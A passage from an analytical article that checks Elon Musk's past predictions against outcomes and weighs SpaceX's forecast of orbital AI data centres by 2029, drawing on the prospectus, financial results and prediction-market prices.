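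His record at SpaceX looks better, though the measure is more generous because it allows a year's delay. The Daily Beast reports that about 150 of the goals concerned the company. SpaceX achieved 32% of them within a year of the target date, and another 19% were achieved later or never. The 32% makes up almost two-thirds of the SpaceX goals with a known result.

In *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, Greenberg and M. left out trivial predictions and those Musk could easily make come true himself. Of the remaining 43, seven (16%) came true on time, including two of 17 about Tesla or cars and two of ten about SpaceX. They acknowledge that his failures may be easier to find than his successes, because journalists may write about them more.

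Musk does not claim to be right every time. He told Patel in February that he picks the most aggressive deadline he thinks has a 50% chance of being met, "which means that it'll be late half the time". He does this because he believes work expands to fill whatever time a schedule allows. He said much the same about his predictions in a 2024 post that Greenberg and M. quote.

Both counts suggest that his dates are optimistic even by that standard. If each of the 43 predictions had an independent 50% chance of coming true, seven or fewer would do so only about once in 220,000 tries, but the predictions were not independent, since many concerned the same late product. The SpaceX sample alone is too small to prove much, because at the same 50% odds, two or fewer of ten predictions would come true about once in 18 tries.

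His success rate has also fallen. He met his deadline for nearly three-quarters of the goals he announced in 2015, but for fewer than half of those he announced in 2020. FlowingData (2026) points out that the number he achieves each year has changed little in the past five years, while the number he announces has grown. His rate seems to have fallen because he is promising more.

### What came early and what came late

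| Forecast | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| xAI runs 100,000 chips as one computer | Autumn 2025 | September 2024, about a year early |
| Starlink offers internet service | About 2020 | Public testing began in October 2020 |
| First flight of Falcon Heavy | 2013 | February 2018, five years late |
| First astronauts on SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule | 2017 | May 2020, three years late |
| Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Driverless rides in parts of Texas by 2026 |
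| Starship reaches orbit | Early 2020 | September 2026, six and a half years late |
| First people on Mars | 2024–2026 | Not yet |

Musk's dates for Mars and driverless cars have been among his worst. In 2014 he hoped people could go to Mars in 10 to 12 years, and by March 2022 he had moved the date to 2029 (WTOP, 2024). In 2019 he was "very confident" that Tesla would have robotaxis the next year, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Worst Predictions and Broken Promises of the Past 15 Years*. More than 60 of the goals in the New York Times count were about self-driving, so the delay in that one technology lowers his overall score.

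Starship has been late too. On 28 September 2019, Musk said he wanted it to reach orbit in less than six months. It reached orbit exactly seven years later.

SpaceX has come much closer to its targets with rockets that already work. Musk aimed for up to 100 launches in 2023, and the company made 98. It aimed for 144 in 2024 and made 138. Both totals come from SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale, and include Starship tests. At Tesla, a 2012 stock plan gave Musk 20 milestones to reach by 2022, and Fortune (2016) reported that he had reached 12 by April 2016.

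Starlink is now a large and profitable business. It began roughly on time but grew more slowly than planned. In 2017 the Wall Street Journal published internal SpaceX forecasts of more than 40 million subscribers by 2025. The prospectus gives 8.9 million at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of the forecast. That number had roughly doubled in each of the previous two years.

Reusable boosters have a similar history. In 2011 Musk presented a plan for both stages of the Falcon 9 to fly back and land. SpaceX now reuses the booster routinely, which no other company had done with an orbital rocket, but it gave up on reusing the upper stage.

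The xAI data centre is the best evidence that Musk can finish ahead of his own dates. But xAI built it on land, with chips and generators it could buy or rent. The long delays came when SpaceX or Tesla had to make something work for the first time, as SpaceX must now do with Starship reuse and AI satellites.

### What a typical delay would do to 2029

New Market Pitch's *SpaceX Milestone Tracker (2026)* estimates that SpaceX's engineering milestones usually arrive two to five years late. It lists Starship's first orbit as only 21 months late, but it dates from April 2026, before Starship had reached orbit. The 21 months presumably run from a target of July 2021 to the first test flight in April 2023. Starship actually reached orbit more than five years after that target.

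If Musk's dates slipped by two to five years, the first AI satellites would fly between late 2029 and late 2032 instead of in late 2027. Orbit would become the cheapest place for AI between early 2031 and early 2034 instead of by early 2029.

Delays also tend to grow with the length of a project, so a proportional estimate may be better. After NASA chose Crew Dragon in September 2014 to carry astronauts, SpaceX took about 2.1 times as long as planned to fly them. Falcon Heavy took about 3.8 times as long as Musk expected when he announced it in April 2011. If the 36 months he gave Patel stretched by the same factors, orbit would become the cheapest place for AI computing between mid-2032 and mid-2037, a range that includes Google's estimate of about 2035.

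Both ranges come from a few of SpaceX's hardest projects, so a shorter delay is quite possible. They also assume that the goal can be reached with enough time, as a late rocket can be finished, but computing in orbit may never become cheaper than computing on land.

The August forecast differs because it also depends on how fast other companies can build on land. Musk's lateness with rockets suggests there will be fewer satellites in 2029, but it is little help in predicting when power and permits will run out. His record outside his own companies is thin. Greenberg and M. found that he was right on two of six predictions about society, but on neither of the two about COVID nor the one about AI.

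### What Musk and his rivals stand to gain

Musk owned roughly 5 billion SpaceX shares before the listing, worth about $700 billion at the valuation the company expected, according to Fortune (2026). Each $1 rise in the share price therefore adds about $5 billion to his wealth. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reports that the shares rose 9.4% to $125.33 on 4 August. That gain made him about $54 billion richer on paper. The shares were still below the $135 at which SpaceX had sold them in June.

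He also controls the company, with 85.1% of the votes before the listing, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). One of his pay awards depends partly on SpaceX building data centres in space that use 100 terawatts, about 200 times average US electricity use. Nobody expects that by 2029, so his existing shares give him a much stronger reason to want investors to believe the 2029 date.

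SpaceX sold those shares largely as a bet on AI. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates that AI made up 93% of the $28.5 trillion market the company told investors it could pursue. SpaceX also needs investors' money. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $10.1 billion on equipment and buildings, including $7.7 billion for AI, while its operations brought in $1 billion in cash.

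Its finances have improved quickly since then. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported second-quarter AI revenue of $2.56 billion, with an operating loss of $1.26 billion. In the third quarter, AI revenue was $7.6 billion, just over half of the company's $14.6 billion total. *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports net income of $4.4 billion for that quarter.

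None of this AI revenue comes from orbit. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* attributes almost all of the second-quarter total to renting out chips, which are on land. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year until May 2029, Morningstar reports. A shortage of power on land, or the expectation of one, would let SpaceX charge more rent for the data centres it already has and make its orbital plan more attractive.

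Musk's financial stake is a good reason to check his figures and to give his confidence little weight by itself, but it does not make the forecast false. He would have the same reasons to promote the plan if it were sound, and his companies know more than outsiders about the cost of building rockets and the difficulty of finding power. The useful evidence is what others can verify, such as launches, satellite weights and completed data centres.

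The same caution applies to everyone else in the argument, including rivals such as OpenAI, Amazon and Viasat. Google has interests on both sides, because it competes with SpaceX but has also owned SpaceX shares since 2015. Benzinga quotes Patrick Bowen as saying that no single engineering obstacle rules out computing in orbit. Bowen runs Neurophos, which is developing chips that compute with light and would gain if satellite builders accepted his argument that such chips would need less power and smaller radiators.

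### The posts and the prospectus

Musk sounds much surer in public than SpaceX does in its legal documents. In January he called AI in space a "no-brainer", according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. In February he said "You can mark my words" before giving his 30-to-36-month forecast, according to the transcript of Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. In April Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quoted a draft prospectus in which the company said its orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability". SpaceX also told investors that the timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

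US law requires companies to list such risks, and doing so helps protect them from lawsuits if things go wrong. Jin therefore read too much into the draft by taking it as a sign of growing doubts inside SpaceX. At least one warning is too cautious. SpaceX told investors that nobody had ever operated or tried to operate AI computing in orbit, but about six months earlier it had launched Starcloud's satellite, which ran AI computing there.

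The warnings specific to this plan are more informative than the general ones. SpaceX says AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". Without full reusability, the company could still launch some early satellites, but more slowly and at higher cost. It also says a breakthrough in energy on land, such as cheaper nuclear power, could greatly weaken the case for orbit. If demand for AI slowed, data centres on land might be able to meet all of it.

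Another warning is that SpaceX may have to discard working chips, because it expects its satellites to wear out before the computers inside them. On land, the owner could keep using the chips or sell them.

The prospectus supports Musk on one important point. SpaceX says that the supply of affordable power and water increasingly limits its data centres on land, though it does not say that growth there will stop in 2029.

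Musk's posts and the prospectus are easier to reconcile if his dates really have only a 50% chance of being met. Those odds justify a warning to investors, but few people who hear "mark my words" would guess they were so low. Regulators have punished Musk for a post before. In 2018 he wrote that he had secured the money to take Tesla private when no financing was in place, and he and Tesla paid $40 million to settle without admitting wrongdoing. But that post was about an existing fact, and it is much harder to show that a forecast was dishonest.

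### What the betting markets can show

Benzinga reported on 14 August that traders on Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events, gave a one-megawatt orbital data centre a 15% chance of going live before January 2029 and a 39% chance before 2035. A Kalshi contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 15 cents implies a chance of roughly 15%. Benzinga, which has a data agreement with Kalshi, did not say how much money traders had bet.

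One megawatt is very little compared with what Musk plans. Seven AI1 satellites would reach it at peak power, or nine at average power. One Starship should be able to carry about 50 satellites. If SpaceX comes anywhere near its schedule, it will pass a megawatt in 2028.

The result of the bet could depend on whether a group of linked satellites counts as one data centre, which Benzinga's summary leaves unclear. If it does, 15% looks low, since SpaceX could start a year late and still have time to launch nine satellites. If the megawatt has to be on a single spacecraft, SpaceX could launch thousands of AI1s without meeting the terms.

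If groups do count, the 15% price is also a rough upper limit on the chance that the October forecast comes true, because orbital computing cannot grow by gigawatts a month by December 2028 without first reaching one megawatt. Anyone who accepts the price should therefore give that forecast a much lower chance. The price is weaker evidence about the August forecast, because growth on land could stop whether or not any satellites were ready.

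Prices for distant events are less reliable because traders have to tie up their money for years. Someone who thought the chance before 2035 was 60% could buy at 39 cents and expect to earn about 5% a year, roughly what US government bonds pay without the risk. Few people would bother, so the price could stay too low. Kalshi has paid interest on open bets, which reduces this problem. The problem is also much smaller for the contract that ends in 2029.

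A few excited traders can also move a price a lot. Fortune reports that false rumours about President Trump's health raised Kalshi's odds of Vice President Vance taking office by the end of the year to 15%.

In May 2026, a market on Polymarket, a rival of Kalshi, was too small for its price to be a useful forecast. According to Struct, a site that tracks such markets, 22 traders had bet a total of $569 on whether anyone would launch an orbital data centre by the end of 2027. To count, a spacecraft must carry at least 100 data-centre AI chips. An AI1 would have 72 graphics processors, so people who bet on a launch could lose even if Musk launched the first AI1 on time.

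Kalshi's August prices are also out of date. Since then Starship has reached orbit and SpaceX has received its licence for the constellation, both of which should have raised the odds. SpaceX now expects fewer Starship flights in 2027 than Musk did in August, but still far more than it needs to put a megawatt in orbit.
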